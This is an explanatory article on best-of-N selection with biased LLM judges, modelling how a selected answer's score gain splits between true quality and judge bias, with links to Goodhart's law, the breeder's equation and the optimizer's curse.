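# Optimising a generator against a biased judge: how best-of-N selection divides its gains between quality and bias

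## Generators, judges and best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better output from an AI system without changing the system. A generator, usually a language model, produces N candidate responses to one prompt. A judge scores each candidate, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Language models generate text partly at random, so responses to the same prompt vary in quality, and a judge that can tell good responses from bad ones can pick one of the better ones. Judges also reward traits other than quality, such as length or a confident tone, so choosing the highest-scoring response selects partly for those traits.

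*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) formally defines best-of-N selection. For a prompt x, the procedure draws N responses independently from the generator, computes a score r(x, y) for each response y, and returns the response with the highest score. The definition requires only that, for a fixed prompt, a response with a higher score should be preferable to one with a lower score. Scores for different prompts need not be comparable, since the procedure never compares them.

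Suppose someone asks why antibiotics do not help against a cold, and the generator writes sixteen answers. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 4 to 64 as typical.) Some answers are three sentences long, some fill a page with headings, and two confuse viruses with bacteria. The judge scores each from 0 to 10, with an average of 6.2. Answer 11 scores highest at 8.1, followed by answer 4 at 7.9. The program returns answer 11 and discards the rest. The reported gain is the difference between the selected answer's judge score and the average, here 1.9 points. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses the same baseline in an experiment with eight candidates per prompt. This baseline, the mean judge score of the pool, is what a random pick would earn on average.

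### Where selection happens, and who judges

The most direct use is reranking at answer time, as in the run above. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that drawing more samples raises the chance that the pool contains a correct solution, but does not ensure that it is selected. Coding agents were an early application. In 2025 All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* described an agent that made five attempts at each software problem and submitted the one with the highest score. The company reported that the agent's success rate rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab sampled ten candidate edits per problem, used model-written tests to cut them to three, and had a model choose one.

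Developers also use best-of-N to choose training data. They fine-tune the generator on the winning responses, and often repeat the cycle with the improved model, so the next model learns whatever the judge favours. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a case with five candidate reasoning traces per training example. Data sets whose candidates differed less in usefulness tended to gain less from the selection. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) covers a related practice, in which a person or a model marks a preferred and a dispreferred response in each pool, and developers train another judge on these pairs.

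The candidates can also be whole systems, such as different versions of a prompt or configurations of a pipeline. A team runs each one on a set of test questions and keeps the one with the best average score. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using LLM judges (large language models that grade responses) to screen such candidates in some settings, but does not treat the judges as reliable in every domain. The arithmetic of selection is the same as for single answers, except that each score is an average over many questions.

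A reward model is typically a language model modified to output a single number instead of text, then trained on human or AI preferences. An LLM judge is a language model that receives grading instructions in its prompt. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, distinguished three ways of using one: comparing two answers, grading a single answer, and grading with a reference solution. Pairwise verdicts can also drive best-of-N, for instance through a knockout tournament among the candidates. A newer kind of judge, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that a typical LLM judge of 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict as a typed decision model. People can also judge, as Chatbot Arena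 users did when they voted between two anonymous chatbots, but they are slow and expensive.

LLM judges became widely used largely because Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But an agreement rate measures only how often a judge errs, not what its errors depend on, which strongly affects best-of-N selection.

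### Constant offset, noise and bias

Suppose a stricter judge scores all sixteen answers about antibiotics one point lower. Answer 11 now has 7.1, answer 4 has 6.9 and the average is 5.2. Answer 11 still wins, and the reported gain is still 1.9. A constant offset, which is an error that is the same for every candidate, cannot change the choice or the gain.

Offsets are common in practice. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a comparison of pipeline configurations, reports that GPT-5.1 gave slightly higher average marks for faithfulness than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did (0.879 against 0.860). If that gap is the same for every configuration, it does not affect which one wins. GPT-5.1 also judged its own answers in this work. Any bias towards its own writing favoured neither candidate, because GPT-5.1 wrote both candidates in every comparison.

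Noise, by contrast, is random variation between scorings of the same answer. When the original judge scores the two leading answers again, answer 11 gets 7.7 and answer 4 gets 8.0, so the winner changes. Over fifty scorings, answer 11 averages 8.0 and answer 4 averages 7.8. Averaging repeated scorings removes noise but requires more calls to the judge. Noise is modest in current LLM judges. Lukassen and colleagues sent the same comparisons twice to five models from 2026, and the models repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on a broad set of user questions.

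Some errors count as noise even though the judge repeats them when it scores the same answer again. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36. The judge may well repeat this mistake, because it comes from a gap in knowledge. But over many test questions such mistakes affect different kinds of answer, so they cancel in an average over questions, though not within a single prompt.

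Bias is a scoring error that depends on a property of the response. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it by comparing an answer with a rewrite that preserves its factual content and logical structure. An unbiased judge gives both the same expected score, and any systematic difference is bias. The expected score is the average over repeated scorings, which separates bias from noise. In the antibiotics run, suppose answer 4 is of average length, answer 11 is twice as long, and the judge gives answer 11 an extra 0.6 of a point for words that tell the reader nothing new. Answer 11 then averages 8.0 and beats answer 4 at 7.8, but without the extra credit it would average 7.4 and lose. Fifty more scorings would not correct the error, because each would include the same credit.

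Such a property is a bias feature, and it harms selection only to the extent that it varies between candidates for the same prompt. If all sixteen answers had been equally long, length would have added the same amount to every score and would not have affected the choice. The relevant quantity is therefore the feature's spread, the standard deviation across candidates of its contribution to the score.

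### The known biases of LLM judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described the three best-known biases of LLM judges, which are favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt, its length, or its having come from the judge's own model. They had too little data to determine whether judges have the third bias. Zhou and colleagues now list twelve biases, including those towards invented citations, attractive formatting, assertive wording, flattery, emotional tone and a claimed majority opinion. Reward models share many of them. When Zhou and colleagues moved attractive formatting from the better response to the worse one, seven reward models reversed between 20% and 50% of their previously correct verdicts.

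Most of the judges in those experiments are now old. Lukassen and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. To separate bias from noise, they sent each pair twice unchanged and once with an added cue, then subtracted the number of verdicts that changed on repetition from the number that changed with the cue.

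| Change to the comparison | Five LLM judges of 2026 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 1–6 | 21 | 37 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 29–38 | 30 | 17 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 26–35 | 14 | 7 |
| Padding on the better answer | 10–19 | 4 | 7 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 0–3 | 2 | 16 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 1–6 | 3 | 15 |

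*Verdicts changed per 100 beyond those that repetition changes, from Lukassen and colleagues.*

Position bias has nearly disappeared from these judges, although all eight typed decision models in the same study still had it. Sensitivity to tone and citations has not weakened. The newer judges unexpectedly score an answer lower for an invented citation or for padding, which does harm when that answer was the better one. The tone and citation figures need some caution, because a language model wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear as well as more emotional, and because penalising an invented source could be sound judgment. The position figures avoid these problems, since swapping two answers does not change their wording.

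Strong models still favour their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers with their authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer, writing well is not enough to give a model a high figure. However, the bias is measured against other models' opinions, and the physicians' review that could replace them is unfinished.

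In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 of a point lower than the outside judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra most likely marks all answers severely, which is an offset, and its own less severely than the rest, which is a bias. However, the instructions did not require rankings to follow scores.

The effect of length remains the hardest to interpret. In the rankings of Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 positions better, while the judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study penalised padding. These findings are compatible if naturally longer answers contain more useful content, since padding is designed to add none. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred artificially lengthened answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter originals. *PRIMEAPE* (2026),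 a multilingual test of judge models, reports that judges chose the longer response in 68.7% of cases where human annotators saw a tie and the judge did not.

Not all of these biases carry over to best-of-N. Position bias depends on the slot a response occupies, so randomising the order turns it into noise, and it cannot arise when a reward model scores each response separately. A judge's preference for its own output has its full effect when the candidates come from different models. When one generator writes all the candidates, the preference mostly adds the same amount to every score, which doesn't change the ranking. It may also affect selection among samples from one model, because their predictability varies and Ansari and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM judges favour text that is predictable to a language model. Length, tone, formatting and citations differ from one sample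 to the next, so selection can act on these features.

### How much of the gain is quality?

In the antibiotics run, answer 11 averaged 8.0 over fifty scorings, a reported gain of 1.8 points over the average candidate. Length accounts for 0.6 points of that gain. If the judge is otherwise accurate, the remaining 1.2 points, or two thirds of the gain, are an improvement in true quality, meaning what the person who asked the question wants from an answer. Selection helped, but answer 4 would have improved true quality by 1.6 points, with a smaller reported gain. Nobody can work this out from the judge's scores alone. Whenever a selected response scores higher than the average one, the question is how much of the gain is quality and how much is bias, and whether drawing more candidates changes the proportion.

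Optimising against a biased judge is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the relevant variant "regressional": selecting on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. That difference is random error in their simplest model, but in best-of-N selection with a biased judge it includes a feature that the judge credits every time.

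## A worked model of how selection divides its gain

In the antibiotics run, two thirds of the selected answer's reported gain was quality and one third was credit for length. That division comes from one pool of sixteen answers, and it would have been different for another pool from the same generator. The average division over many pools depends on how much quality and bias vary between candidates. When both are normally distributed, a few lines of algebra give it exactly.

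### Quality and bias as parts of the score

The simplest model splits the judge's score for a candidate into two parts:

S = Q + B

Q is the candidate's true quality, in the judge's points. B is the contribution of the bias feature, which is the judge's weight on the feature times its amount. If a judge gives half a point for every hundred words that add no new information, an answer with 120 more such words than the average has B = 0.6. Q, B and S are all measured relative to the average candidate for the same prompt, so the winner's S is its reported gain.

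Two assumptions make the algebra easy. Quality and the bias feature are independent, so longer answers, for instance, are on average neither better nor worse than shorter ones. Each also follows a normal distribution across candidates, with spreads σ_Q and σ_B. The sum of two independent normal quantities is normal too, and their variances (the squares of the spreads) add up. The spread of the score is therefore

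σ_S = √(σ_Q² + σ_B²)

Real candidates can break both assumptions. The next section covers features that correlate with quality, non-normal errors, and scores with a ceiling.

### How high the winner scores

Imagine drawing N numbers from a normal distribution with average 0 and spread 1, and keeping the largest. Let e_N stand for the average value of that largest number over many repetitions. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula, which for the largest of N draws becomes

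e_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The expression under the integral describes one draw landing at x while the other N − 1 fall below it. The factor N is there because any of the draws could be the largest.

Evaluated numerically, the integral is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16, 2.34 for 64 and 2.83 for 256, so each fourfold increase adds less than the one before. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that e_N never exceeds √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. They calculate that going from 8 draws to 1,024 multiplies e_N by only 2.3.

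Judge scores in the model have spread σ_S instead of 1, so the winner's expected score is σ_S times as large:

reported gain = e_N × σ_S

### How the gain divides

A candidate that scores three points above average may be unusually good, unusually long, or somewhat of both. The part that varies more between candidates is the likelier source of a high score. Linear regression turns this into a number. The expected quality of a candidate with score S is S times a slope, and the slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Since B is independent of Q, only Q itself contributes to the covariance, which is therefore σ_Q². The slope is

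σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_B²)

For normal quantities, this straight line is exact at every score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same fraction for a reward model whose score equals the true reward plus an independent error. The paper interprets the fraction as showing that optimisation effort is divided between the true reward and the error in proportion to their variances. It calls the error noise, but the proof requires only that the error be independent of the true reward, so the result also covers a bias that the judge repeats each time it scores the same output.

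The winner is a special candidate, because it beat N − 1 others, and one might suspect that this says something more about its quality. It does not. The procedure looks only at scores, and the scores of the other candidates carry no information about the winner's quality beyond what its own score provides. (Lee and colleagues include this step in their proof.) So the slope applies to the winner as well, and multiplying it by the reported gain gives the rise in quality. The same argument with B in place of Q gives the rise in bias:

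quality gain = e_N × σ_Q² / σ_S

bias gain = e_N × σ_B² / σ_S

The two add up to the reported gain. Dividing the quality gain by the reported gain gives the genuine share:

genuine share = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_B²)

The number of candidates cancels out. A larger pool produces a winner with a higher score, but quality makes up the same fraction of the score however high the score is.

The gain divides in proportion to the squares of the spreads, so the larger spread soon accounts for most of it. A bias spread half as large as the quality spread leaves a genuine share of 80%. Equal spreads give 50%, and a bias spread three times as large gives 10%. In the antibiotics run, gains divided two to one in favour of quality on average, which implies a bias spread about 0.7 times the quality spread. As the pool grows, bias grows faster than quality only if bias has the larger spread.

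### A judge with twice as much bias as quality

For a judge with σ_Q = 1 and σ_B = 2, the spread of its scores is √5, or about 2.24, and the genuine share is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

| Candidates | e_N | Reported gain | Quality gain | Bias gain | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.84 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 | 20% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.24 | 1.05 | 4.19 | 20% |
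| 256 | 2.83 | 6.32 | 1.26 | 5.06 | 20% |

*Expected gains over the average candidate, in units of the quality spread.*

In this model, drawing more candidates raises true quality but leaves its share of the reported gain at 20%. The other 80% is bias. Going from 4 candidates to 256 raises the true quality of the selected answer by 0.8 of a quality spread, while the gap between the reported gain and the quality gain widens from 1.84 points to 5.06.

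Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that if a reward model's only problem is independent error of this kind, true reward must rise whenever the judge's score rises. In their experiments, true reward eventually fell, so at least one of the worked model's assumptions failed there.

The reported gains don't show how selection divides them between quality and bias, even when plotted for every pool size. Swapping the two spreads, so that σ_Q = 2 and σ_B = 1, leaves the spread of the scores and the reported gains at 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates unchanged. But it raises the genuine share to 80% and makes every quality gain four times as large.

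Suppose instead that the developers of the original judge halve its bias spread, from 2 to 1. The genuine share rises from 20% to 50%. With four candidates, the quality gain rises from 0.46 to 0.73, while the reported gain falls from 2.30 to 1.46 because the scores vary less. A team that compared the two judges by their reported gains would keep the worse one. With the improved judge, the quality gain from 16 candidates is 1.25, about the same as from 256 candidates with the original.

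A judge with no bias would give a quality gain of 1.03 from four candidates. The original judge needs nearly 60 candidates to match that, and the judge with half the bias needs nine.

### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders have used this result for most of a century. A breeder measures a trait, such as yield, in a population, lets only the individuals with the highest measurements reproduce, and wants to know how much better the next generation will be. The breeder's equation gives the answer as

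R = h² × S

In breeders' notation, the selection differential S is the amount by which the selected parents exceed the population average, and the response R is the amount by which their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the variance in measurements that comes from genes that parents pass on. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on the genetics of selection, finds elements of the equation in work by Karl Pearson from 1903 and credits Jay Lush with popularising it in 1937. In one of the chapter's examples, the population averages 30, the selected parents average 37, and heritability is 0.3. The parents exceed the population average by 7, so their offspring are expected to exceed it by 2.1.

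In best-of-N selection, the reported gain corresponds to the selection differential, the quality gain to the response and the genuine share to heritability. *Selection Response* (Beavis and Lamkey, 2016), a course for plant breeders, quotes a 1963 definition by W. D. Hanson that makes the match exact: heritability is "the fraction of the selection differential expected to be gained". The two cases differ in whether the error is exposed later. Seeds do not inherit the good soil that helped their parent plant, so the next harvest exposes the error, but a padded answer stays padded and the same judge will reward the padding each time.

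Beavis and Lamkey also explain why a heritability figure means little on its own. The breeder has to say which population and environments it refers to, what they selected and where they measured the response. The genuine share needs similar context, because σ_Q depends on the generator and the prompts as much as on the judge. Suppose a new generator writes answers that vary half as much in quality but just as much in length. For the judge in the table, σ_Q falls from 1 to 0.5 and the genuine share falls from 20% to 6%, even though the judge is the same.

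The breeder's equation also separates the judge's contribution from the pool's. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* expresses the response as intensity times accuracy times usable variation. For best-of-N, intensity is e_N, accuracy is the correlation between score and quality, and usable variation is σ_Q. Adding candidates raises only the intensity. A better judge raises the accuracy, and a generator with more varied answers raises the variation.

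### Adding noise

Noise adds a third part to the score, which becomes S = Q + B + ε. If ε has spread σ_ε and is independent of the other two parts, the same regression gives

genuine share = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_B² + σ_ε²)

N cancels as before. In a single round of selection, noise and bias with equal spreads reduce the gain in quality equally. But averaging k scorings of each candidate divides the variance of the noise by k and leaves the bias unchanged.

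If the judge in the table also has noise with a spread of 1, its genuine share drops from 20% to 17%, and averaging repeated scorings can bring it back to 20% at most. A judge with no bias but noise with a variance of 5 has the same total error. Its genuine share is also 17% after one scoring, but averaging sixteen scorings raises it to 76%.

Scoring the winner a second time distinguishes these two judges. With 16 candidates, the measured gain is 4.3 points under both. On rescoring, the winner's advantage falls on average to 3.6 points under the biased judge and 0.7 under the noisy one. The true quality gain is 0.7 points in both cases. If a team's winners keep their advantage when rescored, this shows that the judge has little noise, but not whether it is biased.

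Breeders face the same limit when they measure an animal several times. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* separates temporary influences, which differ between measurements, from permanent ones that are not genetic, such as a poor diet early in life. Repeated measurement averages out only the temporary ones. It also reduces the number of animals a breeder can measure, since a breeder limited to 500 measurements must choose between measuring 500 animals once and 100 animals five times.

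With a fixed number of judge calls, whether it is better to score more candidates or to score each one more often depends on whether the judge's error is mostly bias or mostly noise. Suppose a team has 64 calls and can generate as many candidates as it needs. With the biased judge, scoring 64 candidates once each gives a quality gain of 0.96, and scoring 16 candidates four times each gives 0.77. With the noisy judge, the gains are 0.96 and 1.18, so repeated scoring is better.

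*The Capability Frontier* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a comparison of language models, in which a hypothetical selector picks the best of several models for each question. It estimates that noise inflates the selector's apparent performance by the spread of the noise times √(2 ln L / G), for L models and G samples from each. The inflation falls with the square root of the number of samples and rises slowly with the number of models. The formula somewhat overestimates the inflation for pools of ordinary size, because it uses the upper bound √(2 ln L) instead of e_L. For the 21 models in the paper's example, the bound is 2.47 and the exact value is 1.89.

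Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested how well the formula predicts real selections. Qwen language models wrote four new versions of an instruction at a time, and each version's score was the fraction of test questions a model answered correctly when following it. Hu and Tang repeatedly split 600 questions into two parts, chose the version that scored best on one part, and measured its advantage over the average version on both parts. When they used only 16 questions to choose, the advantage on the other questions was between 1% and 51% of the advantage on those 16, depending on the model and the task.

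The normal model predicted the surviving fraction with an average error of 6 percentage points, across nine settings and question counts from 8 to 256. It overestimated the fraction where a few rewrites were disastrous, because such outliers were more common than a normal distribution predicts. These results are good evidence for the formula where the error is noise, but they do not test it for bias. Both parts of the split used the same measure of correctness, so a bias in that measure would have appeared in both parts and counted as quality.

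### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts reached the same result in a different way. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will on average be disappointed, even if each estimate on its own is as likely to be too high as too low, because the option picked tends to be one whose value was overestimated. This is called the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

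"The Optimizer's Curse" gives an example with three options, whose estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error in the published figures. If the three options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85, which equals e_3 because the whole reported gain is error. If neighbouring options differ by 1 in true value, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22). At a difference of 3, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

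With a biased judge, the disappointment is the bias gain plus any gain from noise. In a business decision, people usually discover it because the chosen project goes ahead and earns less than forecast. In best-of-N selection, it may go unnoticed if the same judge that picked the answers also evaluates the finished system. The judge rewards the bias feature again, so most of the gain reappears in the evaluation.

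The usual correction is to shrink the winning estimate towards the average. In the model above, this means multiplying the reported gain by the genuine share. A team with 16 candidates and the judge from the table would report 0.79 instead of 3.95. The team needs to know the share to do this, which requires a held-out measure of quality for at least a sample of candidates. Shrinking changes the reported gain but not which candidate the team picks, because multiplying every score by the same fraction leaves their order unchanged.

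The order does change if the judge is less reliable for some candidates than for others. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) studied selection from two groups with the same distribution of true quality. The quality estimates were unbiased for both groups but noisier for one. When fewer than half of the candidates can be selected, taking the highest estimates picks too many from the noisier group. Emelianov and colleagues proved that requiring equal selection rates for the two groups raises the expected quality of the selected candidates.

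Suppose quality has a spread of 1 for both short and long answers, but the noise in a judge's scores has a spread of 0.5 for short answers and 2 for long ones. A short answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality of 1.6, while a long one that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality of only 0.6. Best-of-N returns the long one. Over many prompts, this judge would favour long answers as if it had a length bias, although it gives no credit for length. Averaging repeated scorings would reduce the effect.

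### Better judges and larger pools

The genuine share is the quality gain divided by the gain in the judge's score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) instead divides the quality gain by the gain a perfect judge would have achieved from the same pool, and calls this fraction recovery. The paper shows that in the normal model recovery equals ρ, the correlation between score and quality across candidates for the same prompt, whatever the number of candidates. In this section's model, ρ is σ_Q / σ_S, so the genuine share is ρ². The judge in the table has a correlation of 0.45, so it delivers 45% of the quality gain that a perfect judge would have delivered, and 20% of the gain in its own score is genuine.

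Developers more often know a judge's pairwise accuracy, meaning how often it prefers the better of two candidates. Lee and colleagues give the conversion for the normal model:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

The judge in the table has a genuine share of only 20% but still picks the better of two candidates 65% of the time. Halving its bias spread raises the accuracy to 75% and the genuine share to 50%, so judges with modestly different accuracy can divide the gain very differently. An accuracy of 80%, roughly the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with people in Zheng and colleagues' study, would correspond to a genuine share of about 65%. That figure is only indicative, because the study compared different chatbots, which differ more in quality than several answers from one model do, and because a person's vote is a noisy measure of quality.

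Lee and colleagues used the conversion to ask how far a larger pool can make up for a weaker judge. They study agents that write machine-learning programs. A single program can take hours to run, so a judge that predicts which program will perform better saves a lot of time. They compared two levels of pairwise accuracy. Earlier work reported 61.5% for a language model that reasons about the two programs. Lee and colleagues measured 79.4% for ForeCritic, a typed decision model they trained on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. These accuracies correspond to correlations of 0.35 and 0.80.

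With 8 candidates, e_N is 1.42. To achieve the same quality gain as the stronger judge, the weaker judge needs an e_N of 3.21, which is 1.42 multiplied by the ratio of the stronger judge's correlation to the weaker's. This takes at least 907 candidates. If each judge's score is quality plus an independent error, as in the model above, the weaker judge's score would rise by about 9.1 quality spreads and the stronger judge's by 1.8, while true quality would rise by 1.1 in each case.

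A larger pool can raise expected quality while lowering the chance of selecting its best candidate. Lee and colleagues model this with a knockout tournament in which the best candidate wins each match with a fixed probability. At 79.4% per match, it survives the three rounds of an eight-candidate tournament half the time, and the six rounds of a 64-candidate tournament a quarter of the time. The winner of the larger tournament can still be better on average, because a near-best candidate among 64 is often better than the best of 8.

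The figure of 907 illustrates how slowly e_N grows and is not a forecast of what a real agent would need. The two accuracies come from different test sets, and a judge that only compares pairs may not produce one consistent ranking of a large pool. Lee and colleagues checked their formulas by simulation, but they simulated normal scores, so the check confirms the algebra without testing whether the formulas fit real programs. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to write 907 programs. Finally, a normal distribution has no upper limit, so in the model the weaker judge can always catch up if the pool is large enough. Real test scores have a maximum that no program can exceed, however large the pool.

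## When more candidates make the division worse

In the worked model, a larger pool always raises true quality, and quality always makes up the same fraction of the reported gain, but neither result holds in general. If the judge rewards a feature that lowers quality, each extra candidate can make the selected answer worse on average. If quality has a maximum, or if the judge occasionally makes very large errors, quality's share of the reported gain shrinks as the pool grows, and true quality may eventually fall.

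### Bias at the expense of quality

The worked model assumes that longer answers are on average neither better nor worse than shorter ones. Suppose instead that answers have a word limit, so padding displaces useful explanation. Quality and the bias feature then have a negative correlation r, and the covariance of quality with the score becomes

Cov(Q, S) = σ_Q² + r σ_Q σ_B

The variance of the score becomes σ_Q² + σ_B² + 2r σ_Q σ_B, and the genuine share is still the covariance of quality with the score divided by this variance. For the judge with σ_Q = 1 and σ_B = 2, a correlation of −0.6 gives a covariance of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and a variance of 2.6. The genuine share is therefore −8%, compared with 20% when quality and bias are independent.

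| Candidates | Reported gain | Quality gain | Bias gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.66 | −0.13 | 1.79 |
| 16 | 2.85 | −0.22 | 3.07 |
| 64 | 3.78 | −0.29 | 4.07 |
| 256 | 4.56 | −0.35 | 4.91 |

*Expected gains over the average candidate when quality and bias have a correlation of −0.6, in units of the quality spread.*

As N increases, the score rises while quality falls. This happens only when r is below −σ_Q/σ_B, here −0.5. A correlation cannot be lower than −1, so the bias feature must also have a larger spread than quality. Halving the bias spread to 1 while keeping the correlation at −0.6 raises the genuine share from −8% to 50%.

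A team can detect this failure with a small test of the judge's pairwise accuracy. By the conversion in the previous section, the judge picks the better of two candidates only 46% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the judge's errors depend on quality. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a mathematical post on Goodhart's law, gives a short proof that selecting on quality plus an independent error never does worse on average than choosing at random. For any fixed error, requiring the total to exceed a threshold means requiring quality to exceed some other threshold, which cannot lower average quality. Since this is true for every value of the error, it is also true on average. The proof fails for padded answers because those that get the most credit for padding are worse to begin with.

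### A judge with the wrong target

A judge can also help in small pools and do harm in large ones. Suppose readers are best served by 200 words, the generator's answers average 150 words with a standard deviation of 50, and the judge prefers answers closest to 300 words. The winner of four candidates averages 201 words, which is almost ideal. With 16 candidates it averages 238 words, with 64 about 267, and in very large pools it approaches 300.

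The typical (root-mean-square) distance from 200 words is 71 words for a random answer. It falls to 35 with four candidates, then rises to 47 with 16 and to about 71 with 64, which is no better than a random answer. With more candidates, it eventually reaches 100. The early gains came from the judge favouring longer answers when most answers were too short.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) solves a more general version of this problem. The generator is a regression model that produces normally distributed numerical answers. The judge penalises each answer by its squared distance from the judge's own estimate of the truth. More samples always reduce the error if that estimate is close enough to the truth, but if it is far off, the error grows once the number of samples passes an optimum.

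Most of the formulas describe a softer kind of selection, in which any candidate can win but those with higher scores are more likely to. A temperature parameter sets how strongly the scores affect the choice, and strict best-of-N is the limit at temperature zero. At lower temperatures, a judge must be more accurate for more samples always to help. With a perfect judge, the error under strict best-of-N falls in proportion to 1/N².

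Halder and Pehlevan then looked for the same behaviour in language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K data set, and Mistral-7B-Instruct graded the answers with a simple prompt. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples. When the grader was instead Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model that checks each step of the reasoning, the error fell almost steadily as the number of samples grew.

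They describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative. The theory predicts a peak for a poor judge, but other kinds of judge error also produce peaks, so the experiment does not show that Mistral had the wrong target. Both the generator and the judge were also small models, far weaker than those of 2026.

### A ceiling on quality

Many tasks have a best possible result. An answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, and a program can at most pass all its tests. Suppose half the candidates are correct. Correct ones are one point above the average in quality and wrong ones are one point below, so σ_Q = 1. The bias feature is still normal and independent of quality, with a spread of 1. If quality were normal too, the genuine share would be 50% for every pool size.

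| Candidates | Reported gain | Quality gain | Genuine share | Winner is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.75 | 51% | 87% |
| 16 | 2.41 | 0.97 | 40% | 98% |
| 64 | 3.07 | 0.99 | 32% | 99.7% |
| 256 | 3.59 | 1.00 | 28% | 99.9% |

*Expected gains when half of the candidates are correct and the rest are wrong.*

The quality gain cannot exceed one point, and sixteen candidates already provide nearly all of it. The bias feature has no such limit. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises the judge's score by 1.19 points, but only 0.03 of that is quality. The selected answer never gets worse, so selection does no harm here beyond using more compute. But a team that saw only the judge's scores would think it was still making progress.

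When the score has a ceiling, by contrast, adding candidates eventually stops raising either the score or the quality. If a judge marks from 0 to 10, this happens once almost every pool contains a 10. When several candidates get a 10, the program has to choose among them at random.

### Extreme errors

The normal distribution also makes large errors rare. Only one value in 741 lies more than three spreads above the average, and only one in a billion lies more than six above. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large values become rare far more slowly. In one common type, an error twice as large is about eight times rarer, even among very large errors. A judge would have such errors if, for instance, an odd phrase occasionally made it return an extremely high score.

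Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. The Laplace distribution, whose tail is exactly exponential, lies on the border.

The tail of the error distribution determines how strongly a very high score indicates quality. In the example where half of the candidates are correct, a wrong candidate must have an error two points larger than a correct one's to get the same score. The odds that a high-scoring candidate is correct therefore depend on how much rarer the larger error is.

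| Score above average | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 4 | 2,981 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 10 | 485 million to 1 | 17 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

*Odds that a candidate with the given score is correct, for errors with a spread of 1. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.*

With normal errors, a higher score is always stronger evidence of a correct answer. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger as scores rise, so the winner is correct at most 94% of the time, however large the pool. With heavy tails, an extreme score mainly reflects an extreme error by the judge, which is about as likely for a wrong answer as for a correct one. The odds that the winner is correct therefore fall back towards even, their value before scoring.

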